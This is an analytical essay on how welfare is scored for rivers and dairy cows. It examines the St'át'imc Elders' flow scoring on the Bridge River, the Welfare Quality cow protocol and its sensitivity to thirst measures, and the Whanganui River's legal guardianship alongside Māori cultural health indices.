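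### Scoring the river's spirit

In 2011 the St’át’imc, BC Hydro and the province signed an agreement on compensation and future cooperation. The agreement led to St’át’imc's *Bridge Seton Watershed Strategic Plan*, which describes water as connecting people with all other beings in the territory and as having spiritual power. BC Hydro's *Bridge River Water Use Plan* lists "Spiritual and Cultural Value Monitoring" alongside its programmes for fish, wildlife and vegetation. A company owned by the St’át’imc received the contracts for this work.

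On the Bridge River, a fisheries scientist directed the spiritual and cultural programme and Elders helped design it, whereas Māori communities in New Zealand have built their own river indicators. Six to nine Elders visited ten sites and scored each from 0 (least favourable) to 4. Moritz, who joined some of the visits, describes a scale with nine variables, including the voice of the water, birdsong, the smell of the water and of its edge, the water's clarity and movement, and how easily a person could reach it and wade in it. The Elders also scored the Yalakom, a nearby river without a dam, for comparison.

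The first four surveys took place between August 2014 and May 2015, at flows ranging from 1.5 to 13 m³/s. The programme's 2016 report, which Moritz quotes, found little variation in the scores and concluded that spiritual and cultural values did not seem to depend on flow within that range. If that were true, BC Hydro could choose a flow within the range on other grounds without reducing these values.

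The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Each flow occurred in a different season, from 1.5 m³/s in October to 13 m³/s in May, so a seasonal effect could easily have hidden an effect of flow. For example, birds sing more in May regardless of how much water the dam releases. The same report found significant seasonal differences in six of the nine variables, and the seasonal pattern differed between the two rivers for six of the nine. These differences make it hard to rule out an effect of flow, although they don't prove one, because the Yalakom's flow also changes with the seasons. Surveys at several flows in the same month would be a better test.

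A flat score could also mean that the scale left out what the Elders cared about. During the visits, Moritz noticed that they wanted to talk about place names, hunting routes, animals and the families the dams had displaced. They thought deer, moose and bears should be able to wade in the river too. One Elder, Carl Alexander, said that the river's spirit had been gone since BC Hydro drained the water. For him, the difference between 3 and 13 m³/s may not have mattered, because neither flow would bring the spirit back. CICADA's *St’át’imc*, a profile by a research network on Indigenous conservation, is more hopeful and reports that Elders have noticed an improvement in water quality since the monitoring began.

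In interviews, St’át’imc people made several claims about flow that anyone could check against the fish counts, but the scores from 0 to 4 captured none of them. In 2014 Alexander complained that sudden large releases washed away the gravel where salmon lay their eggs, and asked for a steadier flow. Reg Adrian, a St’át’imc fisher and fisheries scientist, said in 2016 that fish had adapted to the low flows until bigger releases swept the young ones out. This fits what the biologists measured in the high-flow years. Alexander also thought that the water warmed behind the dam was bad for Chinook, which is close to the biologists' explanation, though he wanted deeper water for them as well.

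### Who set the terms

Mattison and colleagues consider the planning process a success. Across the province, 22 of 23 such plans ended in consensus, and the St’át’imc later adopted structured decision-making as a basis for their own work on environmental governance. Mattison was the provincial official in charge of water rights when the plans were made, so he was partly assessing his own work. But some St’át’imc also saw benefits. One community leader told Moritz that the settlement had paid for planning, training and political institutions that the nation could not previously afford.

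Moritz is more critical of the balance of power. She draws on the anthropologist Julie Cruikshank to argue that outsiders usually decide which parts of Indigenous knowledge are relevant and then fit them into a scientific framework, where they lose much of their meaning. She considers the Bridge River programme better than most because Elders helped choose the terms, and they valued the chance to get back onto the land. But they found the visits too short and infrequent and wanted the programme to include young people and more of the valley's history. The scores also had to be in a form that BC Hydro's engineers could use.

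The compensation talks show how much can depend on who picks the indicator. According to Perry Redan, a St’át’imc chief, BC Hydro's side proposed to value the lost salmon by how many pounds of farmed chicken would replace them as food. Someone on the St’át’imc side asked how you wind-dry a chicken. The proposal treated salmon as protein, while the St’át’imc were also thinking of the fishing camps where families gather and children learn to catch and dry fish.

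The range of options may have mattered more than the indicators. The water plans did not cover losses from flooding, resettlement and the destruction of traditional fisheries. Several St’át’imc people told Moritz that they wanted a way for salmon to pass the dam, and some wanted the dam removed. The committee compared only different water releases with the dam left in place. The largest release, 9 m³/s, was less than a tenth of the river's original flow, so no choice of weights could have led the committee to recommend restoring the rest.

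## How a farm welfare score behaves in use

Unlike the Bridge River committee, which refused to combine its objectives into one score, designers of farm welfare labels have to combine theirs, because a milk carton has room for only one score. Welfare Quality, a project that the European Commission co-financed from 2004 to 2009, produced scoring protocols for cattle, pigs and poultry, and certifiers in Spain and Finland have used them. The protocol for dairy cows sets out in writing all five choices behind a welfare function, so researchers can score real farms with it and see what changes the result.

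### From 63 measures to four classes

An inspector times how long cows take to lie down, counts the lame ones, checks the drinking points and notes how close a stranger can get before a cow backs away. *Evaluating results of the welfare quality multi-criteria evaluation model* (De Vries, Bokkers and colleagues, 2013) counts 63 such measures, though other papers group them differently and count fewer. Formulas turn the measures into scores for 12 criteria, the criteria into scores for four principles, and the principles into one class for the herd.

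| Principle | Criteria | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | Absence of prolonged hunger, absence of prolonged thirst | Very lean cows, number and cleanliness of drinkers |
| Good housing | Comfort around resting, thermal comfort, ease of movement | Collisions with the stall, tethering |
| Good health | Absence of injuries, of disease, and of pain from procedures | Lameness, deaths, dehorning |
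| Appropriate behaviour | Social behaviour, other behaviour, relationship with humans, positive emotional state | Head butts, access to pasture, whether cows look "relaxed" or "happy" |

The designers fitted the formulas to expert judgement. Thirteen animal scientists used data from real and invented farms to rank the farms and score each from 0 to 100, and the designers set the parameters for the first step to match. Fourteen animal and social scientists did the same for the step from criteria to principles.

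That second step uses a Choquet integral, a weighted mean in which the weights depend on which score is lower. If a herd's hunger score is below its thirst score, hunger gets a weight of 0.73 and thirst 0.27. If the hunger score is higher, hunger gets 0.12 and thirst 0.88. High scores are good, so a hunger score of 80 means few cows are very lean.

| Hunger score | Thirst score | Calculation | Good feeding | Plain mean |
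|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 0.73 × 40 + 0.27 × 80 | 50.8 | 60 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.12 × 80 + 0.88 × 40 | 44.8 | 60 |

Starting at the lower score and adding a fraction of the gap gives the same results. The first row is 40 + 0.27 × 40, and the second is 40 + 0.12 × 40. A plain mean always adds half the gap and the lowest-score rule adds nothing, so the Choquet integral lies between them. The fraction can also differ by criterion. Here, plentiful food makes up for less of a water shortage than plentiful water does for a food shortage. Unlike the product formulas that remain valid when units change, the Choquet integral needs both scores on a common scale, which the experts' 0-to-100 judgements provide.

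### How the designers drew the class boundaries

The last step compares the four principle scores with fixed thresholds. Botreau, Veissier and Perny (2009), who worked on the project, explain this choice in *Overall assessment of animal welfare*.

| Class | Minimum for every principle | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 55 | 80 on at least two |
| Enhanced | 20 | 55 on at least two |
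| Acceptable | 10 | 20 on at least three |
| Not classified | – | Any other herd |

In 55 focus groups across seven countries, members of the public broadly agreed with the proposed criteria and rejected the idea that some matter more than others. The designers partly followed this view by using the same thresholds for every principle. But the scientists set the weights within each principle, and these are far from equal, as the hunger and thirst weights show.

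Botreau and colleagues tried five versions of the final rule on 69 farms in Austria, Germany and Italy. The strictest version required a farm to reach a class's target score on all four principles and left 51% of the farms unclassified. A committee that included a producer group, a retailer, two animal protection groups and veterinarians then helped choose a more lenient version. A farm with scores of 60, 14, 95 and 70 is "acceptable" under the chosen rule but would have been "not classified" under the strictest.

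The chosen rule was a compromise between being too severe and failing to tell farms apart. It also matched inspectors' general impressions of 44 of the farms, while three of the other four versions did not. That match is weak evidence for the rule because the designers had used it to pick the rule.

### What moved Dutch herds up a class

De Vries and colleagues sent seven trained inspectors to 196 Dutch dairy herds and had enough valid data to classify 179 of them. The formula rated no herds excellent, 78 enhanced, 85 acceptable and 16 unacceptable (the team's name for "not classified").

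The team then changed one measure at a time on paper, replacing a herd's actual value with the typical value in the next class up, and recalculated the herd's class.

| Starting class | Measure improved | Herds that moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (16 herds) | Enough drinkers | 13 |
| | Fewer very lean cows | 11 |
| | Fewer severely lame cows | 1 |
| Acceptable (85 herds) | Fewer collisions with the stall | 21 |
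| | Enough drinkers | 9 |
| | Fewer cows lying outside the lying area | 9 |
| | Fewer cows that avoid people | 7 |
| | Fewer cows with lesions or swellings | 1 |
| | Fewer cows with signs of udder infection | 0 |

Four of the 13 herds that gained drinkers rose two classes, from unacceptable to enhanced. A farmer who wanted a better label would therefore have reason to buy a trough before calling a vet about lame cows.

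The comparison is somewhat unfair to the health measures, because the replacement values differed in size. Giving a herd enough drinkers eliminated the problem, whereas the typical share of cows with signs of udder infection fell only from 12.5% to 10.2%. But the herds' health records support the same conclusion. To get a wide range of welfare, the team chose 90 herds from the worst 5% of a pool of 5,000, judged on deaths, udder infections, cell counts in the milk and swings in milk production. The other 106 came from the rest of the pool, and the inspectors did not know which group a herd belonged to.

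The twentieth of herds with the worst health records did not differ in welfare class from the rest. Inspection data confirmed that these herds had more deaths and more udder infection, both of which the formula includes. Health is only part of welfare, so a good formula need not rank herds exactly by their health records, but it is hard to defend one that does not separate the worst twentieth from the rest.

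### Why lameness hardly counted

In one herd in the study, 29% of the cows were severely lame, another 48% were moderately lame, and 57% had lesions or swellings. The herd scored only 14 for absence of injuries, but scores of 65 for absence of disease and 52 for absence of pain from procedures raised its health score to 26. The Choquet integral limited how much the better scores offset the low one, since a plain mean would have given 44, but 26 is above every threshold that could have made the herd unacceptable.

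Udder infection disappeared from the result at an earlier step. The formula treats it as a severe problem once more than 4.5% of cows have a high cell count in their milk, and makes no distinction above that, so herds with 5% and 27% get the same mark. One herd with 36% was still rated "enhanced".

Each health measure also has less influence than each feeding measure, because good health combines 20 measures and good feeding only four. Among the Dutch herds, 95% of health scores lay between 21 and 58, while 95% of feeding scores lay between 7.5 and 100. A herd is rated unacceptable if one principle scores 10 or less, or if two score 20 or less. Health scores almost never fell that low, so they almost never contributed to an unacceptable rating.

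Thirst has the opposite effect. In a larger set of 491 European herds, the median hunger score was 70 and thirst scores ranged from 3 to 100. With hunger at 70, the feeding score is 0.12 × 70 + 0.88 × 3 ≈ 11 when thirst scores 3, and 0.73 × 70 + 0.27 × 100 ≈ 78 when thirst scores 100. Better water points alone can therefore raise a herd's feeding score from the edge of the bottom class to well above the threshold for "enhanced".

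Those 491 herds come from de Graaf, Ampe and colleagues (2018), who tested the formula more severely in *Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores to changing values*. They gave every herd the worst value found in any herd on one measure, and counted how many herds dropped a class.

| Measure set to the worst observed value | Herds that dropped one class |
|---|---|
| Very lean cows | 53% |
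| Observer's rating of the cows' mood | 24% |
| Cleanliness of drinkers | 23% |
| Lameness | 6% |
| Any single disease measure, including deaths | 1–2% |

Again, no herd was excellent. Nine were not classified, eight of them because of their feeding scores. De Graaf and colleagues accept that some of the unevenness is deliberate, since the designers wanted poor scores to count for more than good ones. But they trace much of it to the seemingly unintended effects of the number of measures in each group and the type of formula that combines them.

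### One criterion that predicts the class

A full inspection is slow, so in *Navigating the iceberg*, Heath, Browne and colleagues (2014) looked for "iceberg indicators", a few measures that could predict a farm's overall class and make the rest of the inspection unnecessary. They assessed 92 farms in England and Wales, all of which were classed as acceptable or enhanced. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2021) report in *Using Expert Elicitation to Abridge the Welfare Quality® Protocol* that the availability and cleanliness of water predicted 88% of the classification. They also cite work on broiler chickens in which a few measures dominated the result.

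The formula gives thirst so much influence that the thirst score would predict a farm's class even if it were unrelated to everything else on the farm. The prediction therefore doesn't show that farmers who look after their drinkers also look after everything else, which would have to be true for inspectors to rely on checking only the water. *Navigating the iceberg* calls the prominence of thirst an unintended consequence of the aggregation and not a realistic iceberg indicator.

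The thirst score records what water the farm provides, and nobody checks whether the cows are short of it. The supply affects how much cows drink, but so do diet and weather.

Botreau and colleagues foresaw part of the problem, which is that a small improvement can raise a farm's category when a large one does not. In their example, a farm scores 35 for feeding, 55 for housing, 20 for health and 50 for behaviour. Raising health from 20 to 54 would be a major improvement for the cows but would leave the farm "acceptable", while raising behaviour from 50 to 55 would make it "enhanced". They thought the risk of falling below 20 would still motivate the farmer to work on health, but few herds in the Dutch data were close to that threshold.

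### A simpler index

Tuyttens and colleagues proposed replacing the whole structure with six measures of the cows themselves: severe lameness, deaths, very lean cows, high cell counts in milk, lesions or swellings, and hairless patches. This would cut the inspection of a 100-cow herd from about 6 hours 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes.

They surveyed scientists trained to use the original protocol. Seventeen ranked its measures by importance and put lameness, leanness and deaths near the top. The observer's rating of the cows' mood came last, although it is one of the measures with the most influence on the class. Fourteen of the scientists then rated how badly each of the six problems affects a cow, from 0 to 100. The index is

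index = 100 − 100 × (*S*₁*p*₁ + … + *S*₆*p*₆) / (*S*₁ + … + *S*₆)

where *S* is the median severity rating and *p* is the share of cows affected, divided by the share in a herd near the bottom of the European range and capped at 1. Severe lameness got a rating of 92 and deaths 90.

A farm's score can change when only the comparison group does, as with the river indices that divide each figure by the best value in the sample. If severe lameness became twice as common across Europe and someone updated the benchmark, a herd with 10% of its cows severely lame would score higher, although its cows were as lame as before.

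To test the index, the same 14 scientists who had supplied its weights gave overall scores to 12 invented herds. A curve based on the index accounted for 91% of the variation in their scores. This mainly shows that the scientists were consistent, since both the weights and the scores came from them. The herds also included two that were nearly perfect and two that were terrible on everything, which made a close fit more likely.

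The version that best fitted the experts' judgements also let good results fully offset bad ones, which the Choquet integral was meant to prevent. A different set of experts had informed the formula that limits offsetting. The invented herds may explain some of this disagreement, because none combined one terrible result with excellent results on everything else, which is the case where a limit would matter most.

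### The 2023 repair

The network that maintains Welfare Quality kept the scoring model's structure and corrected its formulas for thirst and disease. Lardy, Botreau and colleagues (2023) describe the changes in *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows*.

The new thirst score rises gradually with the length of trough per cow, and the formula then divides it by 2 if the troughs are partly dirty or by 3 if they are dirty. If cows have 5 cm each, spread over two clean troughs, the score is 80. If both troughs are dirty, it is about 27. The score still jumps between one trough and two, since the same 5 cm per cow at a single clean trough scores only 50.

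For disease, nine scientists scored different levels of each disorder, and the team fitted curves to their answers. The new formula takes the three lowest scores, *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c*, and calculates

*a* + 0.3 × (*b* − *a*) + 0.155 × (*c* − *b*)

The paper assigns the two constants the other way round, presumably by mistake, since raising the middle score would then lower the total. Under the old formula, a herd with udder infection in half its cows and no other disease scored 64.5. If the new curves give 0 for that much infection and 100 for everything else, the herd now scores 30.

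Lardy and colleagues also measured, before and after the repair, how much each input affects the overall class. They took thousands of hypothetical farms, changed one input at a time by a fifth of its range and recorded the average effect.

| Input | Influence before | Influence after |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness of drinkers | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Number of water bowls | 0.25 | Below 0.01 |
| Observer's rating of mood | 0.33 | 0.39 |
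| Very lean cows | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Signs of udder infection | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Severely lame cows | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Deaths | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The repair worked for the number of drinkers and for udder infection. But the cleanliness of the drinkers is now tied for most influential with the mood rating, which trained users had ranked last. Severe lameness counts for less than before, because a stronger disease score reduces the influence of injuries on the good health score. Cleanliness has an advantage in this test because it is a yes-or-no input, so every change takes it all the way from clean to dirty, but that can't explain why its influence grew.

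### Experts as stand-ins for cows

On 44 farms that four animal scientists had scored, the repaired welfare score fitted their opinions slightly better than the old version did, though the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.061). On 60 Dutch farms that local veterinarians had sorted into weak, sufficient and good, it did no better than the old version.

In this protocol, experts act as proxies for the cows. Agreement with them is useful because they know that lameness hurts and that a dirty trough may be only an inconvenience. A formula that contradicts all of them probably contains an error. But if the experts overlook something, such as boredom in a clean and healthy barn, a formula fitted to their scores will omit it too and still match those scores. Experts also disagree among themselves. Lardy and colleagues mention a herd that one expert placed in the best class and another in the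 worst.

Checking the cows' state requires evidence that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as what cows will work for in a demand test or physical signs of their welfare. In *The Relation between Hair-Cortisol Concentration and Various Welfare Assessments*, Van Eerdenburg, Hof and colleagues (2021) measured the stress hormone cortisol in cows' hair. Hair takes up cortisol as it grows, so a few centimetres should reflect about three months of a cow's life. The team shaved samples from about ten cows on each of 58 farms in the same Dutch project that supplied the veterinarians' judgements. If a score tracks welfare and cortisol tracks stress, cows on farms with higher scores should have less cortisol in their hair.

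| Correlation with | Welfare Quality class | Six-measure index |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinarians' judgement | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Cortisol in hair | 0.09 | −0.17 |

Only the 0.59 is statistically significant. The simpler index agrees much better with the veterinarians than the original class does, and Tuyttens and colleagues cite this as support for its validity, but the index shows no clear link with cortisol. The veterinarians' judgements had a correlation of −0.28 with cortisol, which was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

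Van Eerdenburg and colleagues leave open whether the scores or cortisol is the unreliable measure. Cortisol was higher on farms that gave cows more access to pasture, which few people would consider bad for welfare, although the team took the samples at the end of the winter indoors. Long-lasting stress can also weaken the cortisol response, and pregnancy and social rank affect it. With 58 farms, the study could easily have missed a modest link between the scores and cortisol. It therefore does not refute the protocol, but it also does not support the assumption that a score that satisfies experts tracks the cows' stress.

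The more recent *Integrative Multivariate Analysis of Milk Biomarkers, Productive Performance, and Animal Welfare Indicators* (Babiciu, Beteg and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores with milk composition on 37 Romanian farms. The team applied the protocol to each farm and took milk from all 3,377 cows twice, a month apart. Farms with a higher ratio of fat to protein in their milk tended to have better feeding scores and less disease. Signs that cows were burning body fat were associated with more injuries and less comfortable resting. Most of the significant correlations were moderate, between 0.44 and 0.57.

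These correlations are better evidence for the protocol than agreement with experts, because laboratory measurements of milk fat don't depend on anyone's opinion of the farm. Some of the correlations are nearly automatic, however, because the protocol itself uses the cell count in a cow's milk to measure udder infection. With only 37 farms, weaker correlations would not have reached significance, so the reported range makes the typical correlation look stronger than it is. The study also compared milk only with individual measures, criteria and principles, not with the four classes that would go on a label.

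*ANIBAM* (2014), an earlier report for the European Food Safety Authority, tried to predict overall welfare from data that farms already collect. It found mostly weak relationships between the data and the overall welfare score, and judged such a prediction system unrealistic. But the relationships may have been weak because of flaws in the score.

*Animal-based welfare indicators for dairy cows and their validity and practicality*, a systematic review, describes the protocol as widely accepted and useful, and cites a field study in which it helped to identify the risks on particular farms. The protocol can be useful in this way despite the failures of the overall class. A farmer who learns that 29% of the herd is severely lame can act on it, whatever class the formula assigns.

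A more direct test would be to add drinkers on farms chosen at random. The thirst score would rise because the formula counts drinkers. Researchers could then see whether the cows drank more, queued less or fought less at the trough. People would still have to judge how much those changes should count towards a farm's welfare class.

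## Rivers with legal guardians and indicators built with Indigenous communities

New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the river a legal person and gave it human guardians. Unlike the dairy protocol, which specifies every step from assessing the cow to assigning the final class, the Act contains no indicators, weights or formula for working out how the river is faring.

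The Act settled a long dispute between the government, known as the Crown, and the Whanganui Iwi, the Māori tribe for whom the river is an ancestor through whakapapa. The new legal person, Te Awa Tupua, is the whole river from the mountains to the sea, with its tributaries and "all its physical and metaphysical elements". Parliament listed four values that represent its essence:

- The river sustains the life in it and the communities along it, physically and spiritually.
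- It is a single living whole.
- Its iwi (tribes) and hapū (sub-tribes) have an inalienable connection with it and a responsibility for its health.
- Its many streams and communities form one river and work together for its health and well-being.

### Who decides what

Two people hold the office of guardian, Te Pou Tupua. Eight iwi with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides jointly appoint both. According to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River*, the first guardians were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, and Keria Ponga later replaced Turia for a three-year term.

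A separate strategy group has up to 17 members. Up to six represent iwi and up to four represent local councils. The conservation department, the Fish and Game Council and the power company Genesis Energy each have one seat, as do environmental groups, tourism, recreation and primary industries such as farming.

| Body | Main powers under the Act | Part of the welfare function it controls |
|---|---|---|
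| Parliament | Made the river a legal person and listed its values | Who counts |
| Two guardians | Speak for the river and manage some of its bed | Can argue for any indicator or weight, but rarely decides |
| Three advisers | Support the guardians | None directly |
| Strategy group | Identifies problems and recommends actions | Can choose indicators and priorities |
| Councils and other officials | Decide on plans and permits | Weights, and how to combine the river's interests with others |

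Officials must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and values under some laws and "have particular regard to" them under others. They have to explain in writing how they did so, but neither phrase specifies how much weight the river should get. In the dam example, the best plan depended on the weight given to the basin's score, and the four values do not specify that weight either.

The indicators are just as open to interpretation, because the Act defines "health and well-being" to include social, cultural and economic health as well as environmental health. An irrigation scheme that dries out a tributary but raises incomes along the river could therefore count as both harming and helping Te Awa Tupua.

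The guardians also have little control over the water. Nobody needs their consent to take, dam or divert it, or to discharge waste into it, although a council may treat them as an affected party when someone applies for a permit. Permits and private property rights that existed in 2017 stayed in force. The guardians have more control over the riverbed, because the parts the Crown owned now belong to the river, and nobody may sell them while they remain part of the bed.

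### A toolkit for judging participation

Strauss's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Reimagining Participation in International Environmental Law for the More-Than-Human*, examines how far the river took part in the decisions that led to this arrangement. It develops a "multispecies participation toolkit", a set of questions about a decision-making process. Strauss began with principles for involving people well, such as bringing them in early and letting them influence the result, then revised these principles for participants that do not use human language.

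The questions cover who or what counts as a participant, who sets the objectives, where the meetings happen, whether different kinds of knowledge can affect the outcome, and who decides whether the process has met its aims. The answers do not add up to a score. Strauss had expected the toolkit to assess the quality of participation, but concluded that participation was too complex for a fixed metric.

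She applied the same questions to three periods, using court files, government records, oral histories and academic work.

| Period | How people presented the river | What limited its part |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases, 1938–1962 | As property | Judges asked who had owned the riverbed in 1840 |
| Waitangi Tribunal, 1994–1999 | As an ancestor, through story and song | Only Māori could bring claims, and lawyers still cross-examined witnesses |
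| Negotiation and legislation, 2002–2017 | As a living whole whose health mattered | Only people took part, and existing property rights and permits stayed |

In court, the Whanganui Iwi had to present their kinship with the river as a claim of ownership. In 1958 the Māori Appellate Court treated evidence about Māori beliefs only as background to the question of title. The hearings took place in formal courtrooms, often far from the river.

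The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown broke its 1840 treaty with Māori, was more flexible. It visited sites along the river and sat in Māori meeting places, where elders gave evidence in their own language. Strauss thinks the change was still incomplete because the Tribunal kept cross-examination, a form of conflict, even though speech inside a meeting house should by custom be peaceful.

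The first round of negotiations, under terms agreed in 2003, did not produce a settlement. In the second round, the Whanganui Iwi centred the talks on the ideas that the river is indivisible and that its health is tied to the people's. Strauss calls these "motivating ideals", meaning shared values that guide a discussion without dictating its result. She thinks they helped the parties to agree, but she could not observe how because the talks were private. If she is right, the Act's lack of weights may have helped make a settlement possible, even though it makes the Act very hard to use as a welfare function.

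Strauss draws three main conclusions:

1. A formal right to take part does not guarantee influence, because the legal setting determines what participants can argue.
2. Participation did not expand steadily. It depended on the forum and on political conditions at the time.
3. The gains were "non-reformist reforms", changes within the existing system that also unsettle its assumptions and make further change easier.

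The evidence for the first conclusion is good because the same people made much the same case about the same river, and each forum received it differently. The third conclusion is partly a prediction, which can't be confirmed with evidence from only one river.

Strauss also describes the case study as a robust validation of the toolkit, which seems too strong. She wrote the guiding questions while compiling the history of the river, so they were likely to suit it. She acknowledges that the analysis depends on the judgement of whoever applies it. A better test would be to have several people who had not seen her answers use the questions to assess another river.

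### Whether the river is any healthier

The toolkit assesses how people made decisions but doesn't assess what happened to the water, and a river could still be full of silt after a perfectly inclusive process.

While Parliament was considering the bill, a trust representing Ngāti Hāua, an iwi of the upper river, pointed out that the bill included no way of measuring progress. The trust wanted "plain talk about the standards of excellence" for the river's health. Strauss found that the parliamentary committee's report did not address this. The Act makes the strategy group responsible for monitoring its own strategy but lets the group decide whether to do so and how thoroughly.

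There is little public evidence of what the guardians have done. In June 2025 their website had annual reports for only 2021 and 2022. Strauss asked the office for help with her research in January 2024 and followed up twice, but received only an acknowledgement. She warns against concluding that nobody holds the guardians to account, because in Māori governance accountability often works through long relationships and shared duties instead of published minutes. The Act partly reflects this, since it requires the guardians to develop ways of reporting to the iwi and hapū but makes reporting to the general public optional. That may work well for the iwi, but outsiders cannot check whether the river is benefiting.

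Horizons Regional Council monitors water quality separately. Its *State and Trends of River Water Quality in the Manawatū-Whanganui Region* (2018) covers records up to June 2017, three months after the Act became law, so it could serve as a baseline. The council published another regional review, *State and trends for water quality in rivers, lakes, coastal and estuary*, in 2023.

A difference between the two periods would not by itself show that guardianship had worked, because rainfall, farming and other environmental rules also affect water quality. The Act also left existing permits in place, so even an effective guardian might have changed little in the first few years. A more convincing study would compare the Whanganui with similar rivers that have no guardians, using the same measurements before and after 2017.

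### An index built with Māori communities

The Cultural Health Index for streams covers some of what the Act leaves out. Gail Tipa and Laurel Teirney developed it with Māori communities, and the Ministry for the Environment's *A Cultural Health Index for Streams and Waterways* (2006) presents it as a tool for nationwide use. It draws on studies in four catchments, the Taieri, Kakaunui, Hakatere and Tukituki.

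Before anyone scores a stream, interviews with community members help to identify the places that matter. The community then chooses and trains a team of assessors, who visit each site, record what fish are there and fill in a standard form. The manual from the Ministry for the Environment (2006) divides the index into three components:

1. Site status records whether the place has traditional significance for the community.
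2. Mahinga kai, the gathering of food and the places where people gather it, has four elements. Assessors identify the food species now at the site, compare them with those that people gathered there in the past, judge how easily people can reach the site, and say whether they would return to it.
3. Cultural stream health covers the condition of the surrounding land, the banks and the stream itself.

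Assessors convert the number of food species into a score from 1 to 5. Comparing the site with its past can reveal losses that a count of today's fish would miss. A site with five food species might look healthy to a visitor, but not to someone whose grandparents gathered twelve there.

This method gives the community control over more of the welfare function than most of the participatory methods in earlier sections. Members help to decide which sites matter and what makes a stream healthy, and they do the scoring. But someone still has to combine the scores. The Bay of Plenty Regional Council, for example, tested a local version of the stream health component that averages 17 indicators. Averaging gives more weight to the parts of a stream that more indicators describe, so if six of the 17 described the banks and two described the water, the banks would count three times as much as the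 water.

The index also isn't designed to measure the stream's welfare separately from people's. If a landowner locks a gate, the site becomes harder to reach, which could lower its mahinga kai score even if the fish are unaffected. This makes sense in a view based on whakapapa, because losing contact with the river is itself a loss, though a biologist would consider it an error.

### How well the scores match biology

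The usual biological comparison in New Zealand is the Macroinvertebrate Community Index, which combines pollution-tolerance scores for each kind of insect larva, snail and other small stream animal found at a site. In a presentation from Rotorua Lakes, results below 80 are classed as poor and those above 119 as excellent.

Tipa and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a Tool to Facilitate Participation of Maori in the Management*, found that cultural stream health correlated significantly with this index and with another standard set of stream measurements, and that it reflected the effects of land development at least as well as those measures did. The second result is less surprising because assessors look at the surrounding land when they score a stream, so a farm on the banks can lower the score directly as well as through its effect on the water.

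This comparison covered only the cultural stream health component, so agreement doesn't validate the food-gathering scores, which depend partly on people's history with the place.

A statistically significant correlation can also be weak. Among 100 sites, a correlation of 0.2 would be significant at the 5% level, but one measure would account for only 4% of the variation in the other. The size of the correlation shows whether one index could replace the other.

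In the Bay of Plenty Regional Council report, cultural stream health and the invertebrate index ranked sites similarly across the streams studied, and the relationship was highly significant. The researchers then examined the Puarenga catchment alone, which they chose because land use there was known to harm cultural values. They found no significant correlation between the two scores there, and interpreted this as an important difference between Māori and scientific assessments.

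An invertebrate index and a community's own indicator may give the same river different scores and both be accurate, because they measure different things. Suppose a sewage works treats its waste so thoroughly that sensitive insects thrive downstream. The invertebrate index would be high, but a family might still refuse to gather food there because human waste has entered the water.

However, correlations often shrink within one catchment even when two indices measure the same thing. Suppose each index equals a stream's true condition plus its own random error, which has a variance of 1. If true condition has a variance of 4 across a whole region, the expected correlation between the indices is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If sites within one catchment are more alike and that variance is only 0.25, the expected correlation falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. Small samples make the problem worse, since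 even a correlation of 0.6 is not significant with ten sites.

A cultural index that agrees poorly with biological measures may therefore still be valid, but calling it "holistic" is not enough to show that it is. A useful check would be to send two trained teams from the same community to the same sites on different days. If the teams' scores agree with each other but not with the invertebrate index, they are consistently detecting something that index misses. If the teams disagree, the scores may be mostly noise.

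Researchers could also test whether the scores predict what the index is meant to measure. For instance, families should gather more food at sites with high mahinga kai scores, after allowing for distance. This would be a fairer test than checking whether the index predicts insect numbers, and the index could still fail it.

However, teams from different communities may disagree. The Rotorua Lakes presentation describes Māori methods as drawing on the experience of particular iwi and hapū over generations. An outsider with the same form might not notice what has disappeared from a stream. Relying on local experience makes the scores more informative about a place but harder to compare between places, which is a problem for a national index.

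### Who may speak for a river

A guardian has the legal power to speak for the stream, which an index lacks, but does not have an index's written method. Most objections to guardians concern what happens when people disagree about what the river needs.

One objection is that nobody can show the river authorised its spokesmen. The iwi and the Crown appointed them, and the Crown's past treatment of the river caused the dispute. Strauss draws on the philosopher Sue Donaldson and on writers about disability, who describe a "domination contract" in which people who consider themselves competent treat one another as equals and claim a right to govern everyone else, as men did when they spoke for women. Strauss accepts that representation may be necessary at first but thinks it should be temporary.

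The comparison with women works less well for a river, because women could speak for themselves and the injustice lay in stopping them. A river can't speak, so without a guardian, officials would weigh the interests of farmers and power companies with nobody arguing for the river. Joint appointment makes the choice of guardians more legitimate, since neither party to the old dispute can choose both, but the guardians can still be wrong about the river.

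A related objection is that people who speak for nature may present their own values as nature's. Strauss also finds it inconsistent to exclude animals from politics because they cannot communicate in human terms, while letting people say confidently what animals want. Behavioral tests partly answer the objection for animals, but no such test exists for a river. A mink that keeps pushing a heavy door gives some evidence of what it wants, whether or not its spokesman agrees.

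Strauss hopes that people can learn to notice other forms of expression. She suggests that courts treat a flood as a danger to property, but that people on the riverbank might see it as an act of self-determination by the river. This might change how people feel about floods, but it does not solve the problem of proxies. The river would rise after the same heavy rain whichever interpretation was right, so people cannot use the flood to tell whether a spokesman has misread it.

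The anthropologist Veronica Strang (2021) argues in *Envisioning a sustainable future for water* that water systems reflect unequal power between humans and other species as well as among humans. She considers most efforts to leave minimum flows for ecosystems largely token. She proposes that people with many kinds of expertise make water decisions together, with an explicit duty to speak for the non-human inhabitants, and links this to the idea of "pan-species democracy".

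Most seats on the Whanganui's present strategy group belong to iwi, public bodies or human activities such as tourism. Under this approach, a biologist, an elder and an eel fisher might each speak for the eels. If the fisher claimed that eels could cope with a lower flow, the others could challenge the claim with eel counts or memories of earlier droughts, a check that a single guardian would lack.

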